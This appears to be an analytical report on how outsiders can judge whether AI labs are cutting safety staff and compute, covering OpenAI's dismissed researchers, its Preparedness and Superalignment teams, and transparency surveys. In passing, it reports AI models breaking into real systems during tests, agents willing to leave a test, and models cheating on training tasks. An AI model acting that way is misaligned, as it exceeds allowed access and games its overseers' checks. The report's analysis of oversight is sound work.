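The dismissals are weak evidence of how much OpenAI invests in safety. Even if it had only 15 technical safety staff, the low forum estimate for 2025, it would lose three to five in a normal year, more than the two it dismissed. Whether OpenAI replaces the two researchers is better evidence of its investment than why it dismissed them. If it leaves their posts empty or stops their monitorability work, that will be evidence of a cut.

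OpenAI said in its statement that it continued to invest "significant resources" in monitorability, and listed publications as proof. It did not say how many staff or how much compute this involved. The publications make it less likely that the company had abandoned monitorability, but publications appear some time after the work is done, and two of the people who had worked on it had left.

The conflict before the dismissals was more about access than money. Korbak said he had warned colleagues that METR would not see enough of the Hugging Face evidence. OpenAI said Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. METR's inquiry was limited. This suggests that the staff who wanted more outside scrutiny had limited authority, although a safety executive was among those who restricted the inquiry.

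In their letter, the lawmakers also wrote, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, OpenAI put less time or effort into monitoring than its own staff thought necessary, and did so for commercial reasons. The claim comes through a newspaper and a political letter, so it deserves some caution, but it is better evidence of neglect than most resignation letters because it describes a specific shortage and a specific decision.

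The dismissals matter more for their effect on what staff will tell outsiders in future. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Wang worried that staff would be too frightened to tell auditors what was going on. Both have an interest in the dispute, but the fear they describe doesn't depend on who is right. Employees who can't tell what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so they are safer saying less until OpenAI sets out clear rules.

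If the dismissals made OpenAI staff afraid to complain, their silence is weaker evidence that the lab has not cut safety work. Suppose that, before the dismissals, staff would have complained publicly within a year at 40% of labs that had cut safety work and at 10% of labs that had not. A year without complaints would lower a 20% suspicion of a cut to about 14%. If fear reduced those rates to 10% and 5%, it would lower the suspicion only to about 19%. The numbers are invented, but any fear that suppresses true complaints will have this effect. A complaint that does appear may deserve more weight than before if the person making it has more to lose.

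## Press reports of dissolved and merged safety teams

A lab can close a safety team without anybody resigning by moving its members to other teams. Labs seldom announce this, and the members may not update their profiles for months, so outsiders usually hear of it from a journalist with a source inside the company. These reports describe the organisation chart, so even an accurate one can leave it unclear whether safety work has lost any staff, compute or authority.

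### What happened to the Preparedness team

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but no single team was now responsible for the work as a whole.

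OpenAI replied: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Its spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin added this response to the article on 18 August, and pointed out that the Financial Times had described much the same division of work and had not withdrawn its report. Engadget apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) for the article's first version, and said it understood that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness, "which is the only change to the team".

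Both sides therefore accept that each kind of risk has its own lead, but they disagree about whether the people under those leads still form a team. If the only change was that Scandinaro left the post, the same people still work together and the Financial Times was wrong. If the newspaper was right, they now belong to separate groups, and "Preparedness team" is at most a collective name for them.

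Neither account gives the number of people who worked on preparedness before or after July, or the amount of compute they had for testing models. It is also unclear whether the cyber lead, for example, can delay a release or only advise Jain.

OpenAI had described a similar arrangement more than a year earlier. In April 2025 Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of preparedness weeks before, without an announcement. A spokesperson told the newsletter that several teams now shared the preparedness work. A staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, had taken over governance. In July 2024 Candela's predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, had also lost the post without an announcement.

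The post then apparently stayed empty for about ten months, until Scandinaro arrived in February 2026. This helps OpenAI's case a little, because it shows that the company could leave the post empty and still think it worth filling later. It also makes the Financial Times report harder to interpret. If several teams already shared the work in 2025, OpenAI could hardly have split it up in July 2026 unless Scandinaro had consolidated it in between.

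He may have done so. When Scandinaro joined, Altman said the two would work together to make changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. He held the post for less than six months. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, the Italian news agency Adnkronos' account of the Financial Times report, says that he stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves. He could be the self-improvement lead in OpenAI's statement, though the spokesperson named none of the three. OpenAI kept his expertise but narrowed his responsibility from all catastrophic risks to one.

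Losing a single head matters most for dangers that span several subjects. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, involved the agents' hacking ability, their containment and their willingness to leave the test. A cyber lead might have seen only part of that. Jain could coordinate across subjects herself, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

### One report, many articles

Anyone searching for news of the Preparedness team in August would have found many reports that appeared to confirm its dissolution. Constantin, Engadget, Adnkronos, ETV Bharat and CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* all took the story from the Financial Times. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, presents the dissolution as fact.

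An observer who counts the five articles separately would greatly overestimate the probability of a cut. As before, one signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises that probability from 20% to 43%. Five independent signals of that strength would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raise the probability to 98%. Since all five articles had one origin, they count as one signal and the probability stays at 43%.

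Copied reports also introduce errors. CTech calls Denise Dresser, who left OpenAI that August, its chief financial officer, but she ran its revenue organisation. Engadget wrote of "staff cuts", while Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Adnkronos lists three safety teams that OpenAI had already dissolved, then calls Preparedness the third when by that count it would be the fourth. None of these errors came from a bad source inside OpenAI, but a reader who saw only the copy could not tell.

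OpenAI's denial also counts as only one denial, because the company gave identical wording to at least three outlets. The corrections added one new piece of information, Engadget's remark about the "only change".

### Who was in a position to know

A leak is more convincing when several independent sources give the same account. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, February 2026) reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, citing ten current and former employees. The ten may share a grievance or be repeating what they heard at the same meeting, but they are unlikely to have all misunderstood. Their claim was also about resources, though it covered long-term research in general, not safety specifically.

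The accounts of the Preparedness story give much less detail about who the sources were. CTech mentions one, who told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough. That quote describes morale at a company that many executives had recently left, and is hardly evidence about whether a particular team still existed.

Even employees can't always tell whether a safety team has been dissolved. One former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised", or who was working on it. Such an employee could honestly report that a team had vanished when it had only moved. An account from someone who belonged to the team or managed its budget would be much harder to dismiss.

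Such a person may also resent what happened. Resentment is more likely to affect word choices such as "disbanded" than claims about who reports to whom, which colleagues could easily correct. The concrete details in a leak therefore deserve more trust than its overall judgment of what happened. OpenAI had its own motives. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, and a story about it closing its catastrophic-risk team weeks after the Hugging Face attack was unwelcome. The dismissals that October may have made future leaks rarer, so those who still talk to journalists could be angrier or braver than earlier sources.

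Documents avoid some of these problems. Three weeks before the reported end of the Preparedness team, Wired described a memo in which OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff about another reorganisation. A memo records the date, job titles and reporting lines, so these details don't depend on anyone's memory. But managers write it for employees, so they may present a demotion as an opportunity and are unlikely to list the compute each team will lose.

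### Reading a denial

The statement "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" rules out only a formal closure. It would still be true if OpenAI had kept the team's name but moved half the members elsewhere, or had kept every member but taken away their say over releases. OpenAI could have helped rule out these possibilities by saying how many people were on the team in June and in August.

Engadget's version, in which only the head changed, rules out much more. A single member whose profile showed a transfer in July would refute it. A company has reason to be accurate when outsiders can check a claim so easily. But Engadget presented the claim as its own understanding and did not attribute it to anyone, so OpenAI may never have committed to it.

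OpenAI answered an earlier leak less directly. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions weren't very fair, but the company did not give a different testing time. This reply does little to weaken the report, and how long testers had with a model is more useful to know than how the company organised its teams.

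OpenAI apparently explained the Preparedness change before denying it. Constantin and Engadget both report that the company called the change streamlining ahead of the share sale. If OpenAI was answering a question about the team, the Financial Times report probably had some basis. The remark is much weaker evidence if OpenAI was describing the wider reorganisation.

Even knowing for certain whether OpenAI had dissolved the team would leave a careful observer unsure whether it had cut safety work. The starting suspicion is again 20%, and we can assume that labs that cut safety work dissolve a safety team 30% of the time, while other labs do so 10% of the time. Certainty that OpenAI had dissolved the team would then raise the suspicion to 43%, and certainty that it had not would lower it to 16%. An observer who thought the Financial Times 60% likely to be right should end up at about 32%.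 These rates are guesses, but they show why the dispute over the word "disbanded" got more attention than it deserved.

### Other teams that disappeared

The Preparedness story seemed plausible to many readers because OpenAI had closed safety-related teams before. Its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, ended in October 2024, and other departments absorbed it. Miles Brundage, the team's senior figure, disclosed this when he resigned, and nobody disputed it.

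OpenAI then disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". The columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to be wary of his tone but matters less for the headcount and job title, which are easy to check. OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote its mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. This work may have been closer to communication than to safety research, so a strict count of safety staff might exclude the seven. Achiam had left OpenAI by August.

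Chen's memo came in July 2026, as Johannes Heidecke was leaving as head of safety systems. According to Stan, who cites Wired, the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice president of research and safety. Jain would be interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent one. It was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. By August its spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", which could mean the search had ended or just that the spokesperson had shortened the title.

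Heidecke's work had included the preparedness evaluations, so the memo and the reported end of the Preparedness team may reflect two stages of one reorganisation. An observer who treats them as separate signals risks counting the same decision twice.

Adnkronos reasonably argues that so many closures are unlikely to be a coincidence. But OpenAI has also created small safety teams readily, and a company that creates many small teams will close many of them. Journalists also tend to cover closures more prominently than launches. In each of these cases, most of the staff moved elsewhere in the company, so the number of closures doesn't show how many safety jobs were lost. The closures are better evidence that safety teams at OpenAI rarely stay independent for long.

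OpenAI also lost leaders outside safety that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported Dresser's departure from the revenue organisation alongside the exits of Heidecke and of the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had lasted less than a year. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, had also left. The departures on the commercial side make the safety exits less surprising in a company that had not cut safety work, which lowers the exits' likelihood ratio.

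Meta is a useful comparison because the dispute was over what the change meant, not whether it happened. In November 2023 The Information, citing an internal post, reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group that built generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta's spokesperson confirmed the move and said the company would keep investing in responsible AI and that the staff would continue to support that work.

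Even with a document and a confirmation, outsiders couldn't tell how much time the former members still spent on responsible AI. Business Insider had earlier reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before putting its ideas into practice. If so, its members may have had little independence to lose. The team's concerns, which included fairness and bias, also differed from the catastrophic risks that Preparedness handled. But the case shows that, at other companies too, confirming a reorganisation doesn't establish its effect.

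### Influence or independence

According to CTech, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the 2026 restructuring as a way to get "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". This is a serious argument, because safety staff who work with the people training the model can spot a problem early, while the training data or the reward is still easy to change. They also learn about plans that a separate team might not hear about until late.

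The argument against merging safety and product teams is that their disagreements may never reach the chief executive or the board. The head of a separate safety team can take an objection there, but after a merger, the executive in charge of both can settle the matter before anyone else hears of it. Safety work can also lose priority gradually. A biosecurity specialist in a product group will sooner or later get an urgent request from that group, and if this happens every week, most of the safety work will stop without anyone deciding to stop it.

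Both effects can occur at once. Safety staff might gain influence over how the company trains a model while losing the power to hold back its release. The table lists what an observer could look for in the year after a merger.

| What to check | If safety work gained influence | If it lost independence |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | The company names a lead for each risk, and one person for risks that combine them | Leads are unnamed or change often, and no one covers the combinations |
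| Staff | Former members still do safety work, and the company replaces those who leave | Former members take on product work, and their old posts stay empty |
| Release powers | Safety staff can delay a release, as before | Safety staff only advise the executive in charge of the launch |
| Output | Risk assessments appear on time and cover as much as before | Assessments arrive late, cover fewer tests or stop |

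The early evidence on OpenAI is mixed. The company named Jain but not the leads below her. There are no reports of job losses in the Preparedness team, but its size has not been reported either. OpenAI has continued to publish risk assessments. Its statement on the October dismissals, reproduced by Financial Express, cites a system card (a report on a model's safety tests) for GPT-6 Astra. Much of the testing behind that card could predate the reorganisation, so later cards will be more informative.

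The content of those cards and of safety frameworks matters as much as their existence, because checking only that they exist can miss a dropped commitment. Obsolete reported that in April 2025, shortly after the earlier change in preparedness work, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. The company updated its Preparedness Framework the same week. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see the update, but noticed that OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained to be better at risky subjects such as bioengineering.

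According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company wrote that it had paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Holding back a model costs money and helps competitors, so this is fairly good evidence that somebody at OpenAI could still stop a release after the merger.

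The evidence that the merger led to the stricter rules is weaker. OpenAI introduced the rules after the Hugging Face incident, which happened in the same month as Chen's memo, and might have done so however its safety staff were organized. An outside observer can't separate the effect of the merger from that of the incident. A better test will come when the incident is further in the past and a profitable launch is waiting.

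The post is also vague about who makes the decision. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to the company. In April 2025, its spokesperson had said that the group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was in charge of all decisions about which safeguards a model needed. The new wording could mean that the group now reviews only some cases, or it could just be loose drafting. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing how many models the group reviewed in a year and how often the company went against its advice.

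## What the companies disclose, and what the law requires

The labs know how many people and chips their safety teams have, and could end much of the guesswork by publishing the numbers. Occasionally a lab releases a figure, but it usually describes a single week, a temporary transfer or a promise, so outsiders have no earlier figure to compare it with.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

On 31 August 2026, after Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic described its changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company said it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that some researchers had switched from training models to safeguards and security. It also said its product teams had stopped developing most new features.

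The move was temporary and began in early April, well before Anthropic disclosed the break-ins. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Some press coverage made the move sound current. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company "is reallocating resources", and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that it "is seconding" the engineers. Fortune (2026) gave the April start date. Someone who read only Axios and ITPro would probably have recorded a new investment in September, when most of it had already ended.

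If all 150 worked full time on the effort for three months, they did as much work as about 38 people do in a year. That is about a third of the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had counted at Anthropic. The effort needed no job postings because the engineers already worked there. If the product teams had advertised for replacements, the careers page could even have made Anthropic seem to be shifting toward product work.

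Professional profiles might have missed the transfer too, since few people change their job title for a three-month assignment. If profiles had recorded it, the result could have been more misleading. Suppose 50 of the engineers went to security, which Glass.ai counted as safety work, and all 50 updated their profiles. A count would have found about 169 safety staff in May and 119 in August. An observer would have reported a 30% cut when the company had only sent borrowed engineers back.

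The categories are also wider than safety research. The engineers and their colleagues reduced the number of accounts with access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customer data, blocked most outgoing internet traffic and retired old infrastructure. Some of this makes it harder for a thief to steal a model, or for a model to escape. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security as a priority alongside safeguards, alignment and policy, so the company can fairly call the security work safety work. Reliability and privacy mostly serve customers, and Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 150 went to each category.

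The transfer may even have taken time away from safety research, including alignment projects. Anthropic wrote that the effort took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary, but did not say which research.

Another disclosure in the same post got less attention, though it bears more directly on neglect. Anthropic checks the simulated tasks its models train on, because a task that a model can pass by cheating may teach it to cheat elsewhere. By spring 2026 the company was producing these tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. Safety checking had therefore fallen behind capability work, which is deprioritization in relative terms, and the company then made a substantial sacrifice to catch up. Counting staff or papers would not have revealed the lag or the freeze.

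Anthropic had also thrown away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February, after noticing signs of cheating. This is evidence that people who worry about a model's behaviour can get compute spent on their concerns, but it is weakened by the fact that a model that cheats at its tasks is also a worse product. A decision that cost sales and brought no commercial benefit would be stronger evidence.

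### Money, promises and prospectuses

Anthropic's September 2026 figure of 6% of research compute for safety is closer to what an outsider needs, because it has a clear denominator and a stated rule for doubtful cases. But it covers one week, and a large experiment starting or finishing could change a weekly figure considerably. A second measurement under the same rule would be much more useful than the first.

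OpenAI has published larger numbers, including its 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it cited a $25 billion commitment by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The money is for curing disease and for what OpenAI calls AI resilience, which includes independent testing, industry standards and some basic safety research. The foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of it within a year of March 2026.

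This promise could do a great deal of good, but a different body made it, largely for work outside the company. Whether it is kept therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's own safety teams are growing or shrinking.

A share prospectus should be a better source, since investors can sue over false statements in it. Anthropic's draft prospectus gives the company's total headcount, but The Indian Express found no safety research figure in it to divide by that total. Any prospectus OpenAI publishes will be worth checking for both figures. Even a prospectus that breaks down research spending may leave safety out, because investors care mainly about costs that are large or risky for the business.

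### Asking the companies directly

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks AI companies directly about staffing. It emailed a survey to nine of them for its Summer 2026 index. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

The question is well designed. A full answer lists each team that works mainly on technical safety research, describes its work in a way that separates immediate product safety from longer-term work, and gives the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and engineers, counting each person once under their main team. The question doesn't cover compute or budget.

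Of the five companies that replied in 2026, only Z.ai gave a number. Anthropic and Meta named teams, and Google DeepMind apparently left the question blank. The institute had asked the same question in July and December 2025.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Multiple teams", no number | Seven teams and projects, no number | The same seven plus Preparedness, no number |
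| Anthropic | No survey answers | Teams named, no number | Teams named, no number |
| xAI | Three people, plus one in product safety | Apparently blank | Survey not returned |
| Z.ai | Confidential | 20 to 30 | More than 10 |

Z.ai is the only company with two figures for safety staff, and they can't be compared. In December, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), it had 20 to 30 people across an evaluation team, a safety team and a post-training team, which works on the later stages of training. In 2026 it listed only a "Safety Center" with "10+" technical staff. It may have cut its safety staff by half, stopped counting post-training engineers, or changed nothing, since "10+" could mean 25.

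xAI's four people, reported in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July, are the only staff figure from a US lab in any of the three surveys. The company's later silence is slightly suspicious, because it had shown that it was able and willing to answer. OpenAI's silence is less informative, since it has withheld the number every time.

Whether a team appears on OpenAI's lists proves little. Preparedness was missing from the December 2025 list, when the team had no permanent head, but appeared on the 2026 list, a few months before the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved it. OpenAI introduced both lists with the word "include", so an omission may mean nothing. If Preparedness is missing from the next list, that will only weakly support the newspaper's report.

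The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it in its survey and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also lets companies skip any question, asks them not to share confidential information and plans to publish all the replies. A lab that treats its safety headcount as confidential can therefore return the survey and get credit for taking part without revealing anything about staffing.

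The index's grades don't fill the gap. Seven reviewers grade each company on published evidence and survey answers, and each reviewer decides how to weight each item. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the last two editions, but the institute had added a new reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The evidence also includes the companies' safety publications, so someone who has already counted papers would double-count them by treating the grade as a separate signal.

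The index is more useful for judging how much authority safety staff have. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. If this is right, neither company has clearly given its safety staff the final say, regardless of how many it employs.

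### Scoring companies on what they reveal

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, each covering whether a company discloses a particular fact about its flagship model. One indicator covers how the company divides compute among the teams that build and release the model. Others cover the total compute used, including experiments, and how the company organises its employees. The indicators on labour concern the people who produce training data, not safety staff.

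A detailed answer on compute allocation could give outsiders the information they want if it listed safety separately. But companies earn credit on the index for disclosure, not investment, so one that disclosed giving 1% of its compute to safety would satisfy the indicator as well as one that disclosed 10%. The question also covers only one model, while much safety research serves several models or none in particular. And companies get credit for publishing a breakdown even if no auditor has confirmed it.

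Wan and colleagues gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Most of the others submitted their own reports, and those that did scored considerably higher. A company can therefore score low because it put little effort into paperwork or because it decided to keep something secret.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that 2025 was the first year with revised indicators, so some of the fall may come from harder questions. Wan and colleagues also found cases in which a company had stopped disclosing something it used to disclose, and these are better evidence than the average that the labs have more to hide. Training compute was among the subjects they found companies disclose least about. A lab that won't publish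 how much compute it used to train its main product is unlikely to volunteer how much it gave to a safety team.

### What a legal duty would have to cover

Governments can demand information that companies won't disclose on their own. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a guide to the obligations many of these companies face. It covers the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, and state laws including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

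The kind of duty a law creates matters a lot for safety resources. If a company has to hold adequate resources, somebody must decide what is adequate, and outsiders get no number. If it has to report its resources to a regulator, officials could notice a cut, but the public would learn of it only if those officials acted or published the information. If it has to publish its resources, anyone could compare one year with the next.

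The exact wording of the EU code's safety chapter and of SB 53 determines which of these duties, if any, a lab has. The company statements and survey answers described above aren't enough to establish that. Until someone checks the wording, an observer shouldn't treat a signature on the code, or compliance with SB 53, as evidence that a lab's safety team is well funded.

TechNet, an industry group that represents Google among others, opposed SB 53 partly because it said the bill's disclosure and reporting requirements could expose trade secrets or worsen security weaknesses. That worry is reasonable for a detailed description of a lab's defences, but much less persuasive for a headcount, from which a competitor or an attacker could learn almost nothing. Compute is in between, because others could use a lab's total to guess roughly how large its next model will be, though publishing only the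 percentage used for safety would reduce the problem.

Whistleblower protection could bring out some facts even if companies had no duty to report them, but it suits other kinds of wrongdoing better. The institute asked companies which concerns their internal policies cover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all included breaches of the company's own safety framework and pressure to compromise safety standards. Anthropic and Meta also selected an option covering discrepancies between public claims and internal practices. OpenAI did not, but that option also mentions misleading statements about AI capabilities, so it is hard to tell which part led OpenAI to leave it out.

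An employee who saw a safety team shrink from 100 people to 70 might have nothing to report under any of these headings unless the company had publicly committed to keeping 100. Specific public commitments therefore help outsiders, who can check them and can also learn of a breach if an insider reports it.

Even a protected report may never become public. Meta, for example, is developing a procedure under which reports of catastrophic risk go to an internal governance body and two senior managers. Such a report might lead the company to fix the problem, but outsiders wouldn't learn of it unless the employee also went to a regulator or a journalist.

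### A minimal disclosure

Companies could answer most of the questions that outsiders now try to answer from LinkedIn and leaks by publishing a short table once a year. It would need to include the number of safety staff under a fixed definition, the compute they actually used, and the company's total staff and compute. The example below is for an invented lab.

| Yearly average or total | First year | Second year |
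|---|---|---|
| Staff on long-term safety research | 40 | 36 |
| Staff on testing and safeguards | 80 | 130 |
| All staff | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Compute used for safety research (million chip-hours) | 6 | 9 |
| All compute used (million chip-hours) | 100 | 200 |

A reader can see that the lab hired heavily for testing while its long-term research team shrank from 2% of staff to 1.2%. Safety research used 50% more compute than the year before, but its share of the lab's compute fell from 6% to 4.5%. The lab's spokesperson and its critics could still disagree about whether this is neglect, but both would be using the same figures.

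The easiest way for a lab to improve those numbers without changing its work is to reclassify people. If it moved ten engineers who train models to follow instructions into "long-term safety research", the headcount would be 46 instead of 36, and a 10% fall would become a 15% rise. Publishing the definition with examples makes this harder, particularly if the lab has to recalculate the previous year's figure whenever the definition changes. The lab should also count contractors and fellows separately, because it can easily add them just before a count.

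With yearly averages, a lab can't inflate its headcount much by borrowing staff for a single day, but it still can by borrowing them for months. The invented lab could reach its average of 130 testing and safeguards staff with 92 or 93 permanent employees and 150 product engineers on loan for three months. The engineers would do real work, as they did at Anthropic, and the lab should get credit for it. But a reader who took the 130 for a permanent team would greatly overestimate what it could do the following year, so temporary transfers need to be reported on a separate line.

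Compute is easier to manipulate because so many experiments serve two purposes. Suppose the lab relabelled 3 million chip-hours of work on making models follow instructions as safety research. Its safety total would rise to 12 million, and the share would be 6% again. Anthropic's rule, which counts work as capability research if it serves both aims equally, limits this, but someone at the company still has to judge whether the aims are equal. A lab could also give safety researchers its oldest chips, or overnight hours that nobody else wants. Adjusting the hours for each chip's speed would account for the older chips. To show whether safety researchers get only the unwanted hours, the lab would also need to report how long their experiments wait in the queue.

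Reporting the compute a safety team used, rather than the compute it was promised, stops companies from announcing a generous allocation that the team never receives, which is the most obvious trick. It creates a smaller problem, since a team that needs to show high usage can run wasteful experiments. Low usage isn't always a sign of neglect either, because the researchers may have needed few chips and received all they asked for. Publishing requests alongside usage would help distinguish such a team from one that was denied compute, although staff who expect a refusal may stop asking.

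A company can make safety's share look larger by leaving things out of its totals. If the invented lab served some customers from a partner's data centre and excluded those 50 million chip-hours, its total would fall to 150 million and safety's share would return to 6%. It could also reduce its reported headcount by moving its sales force to a subsidiary. The totals should therefore cover the whole group and any computing power it rents, and the headcount should match the one in the company's accounts.

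An outside auditor with access to the payroll and to the software that schedules jobs on the chips could catch most of this, except where people honestly disagree about what a piece of research is for. But an auditor couldn't prevent a lab that publishes voluntarily each year from stopping after a bad one. If a lab published its safety headcount three years running and then stopped, outsiders would have good reason to suspect a cut, whereas they can infer little from the silence of a lab that has never published it.

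## Testing the signals on OpenAI's Superalignment team

Outsiders rarely find out whether their guesses about a safety team were right. OpenAI's Superalignment team is an exception, because the company publicly promised compute for its work, and people who knew the team later described what it got. We can therefore compare what they later said with what a careful observer would have concluded in the spring of 2024, before the accounts were public.

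### From the pledge to the dissolution

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it on a very large scale. That would take a lot of compute, and OpenAI pledged 20% of what it had "secured to date". Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

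In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever lost his board seat. He never came back to work, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), but he didn't formally leave until May 2024. Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding it and giving them other jobs in the company. Publicly, it described this as "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Engadget's *The OpenAI team tasked with protecting humanity is no more*.

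When the team's two leaders left, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence that was safe and beneficial. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Leike wrote he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. CNN (2024) also quoted him as saying, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute". He said this had happened over the past few months and that the research was getting harder to do. His remark about shiny products got more attention, but the one about compute is better evidence because it specifies a resource and a period.

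Altman replied, agreeing with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. In a longer post, he and Greg Brockman said they had been willing to delay releases over safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Kahn read the same post as a move away from theoretical work on making future models safe and towards testing models under development. If Kahn was right, OpenAI was openly giving less weight to the long-term research it had created the team to do.

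### What the team received

Kahn's article of 21 May 2024 relied on about six unnamed people familiar with the team. They all said that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. The company set compute budgets quarterly, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budgets. According to these sources, the leadership routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

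OpenAI refused the team's requests for more compute, and one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas. These refusals are stronger evidence of deprioritization than the low total. A team of about 25 might use little compute because it needs little, and OpenAI could then have failed to deliver the 20% without withholding any compute the team needed.

Kahn's sources didn't say how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests for compute. Chips were scarce, and if OpenAI refused product teams just as often, the refusals show a company-wide shortage rather than particular neglect of safety. But a reserved share of compute is only useful if it protects a team when chips are scarce, so refusing the Superalignment team while it was far below its share is hard to reconcile with the pledge.

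The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said access got worse after the fight over Altman in November. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute allocation, and he was gone. The sixth said the problems had existed from the start. The decline that the five described would count as deprioritization. If the sixth is right, OpenAI broke or postponed a promise, but the team may never have had compute to lose.

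TechCrunch reported a similar complaint a few days before Kahn did. According to Best of AI's summary of that article, product launches had taken up the leadership's attention while the team struggled to get the investment it needed. An outsider can't tell whether TechCrunch's source was also one of Kahn's six. Quartz's story repeated Fortune's reporting and added no evidence.

### What 20% meant

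One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. The table shows how much these interpretations differ, assuming that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
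|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
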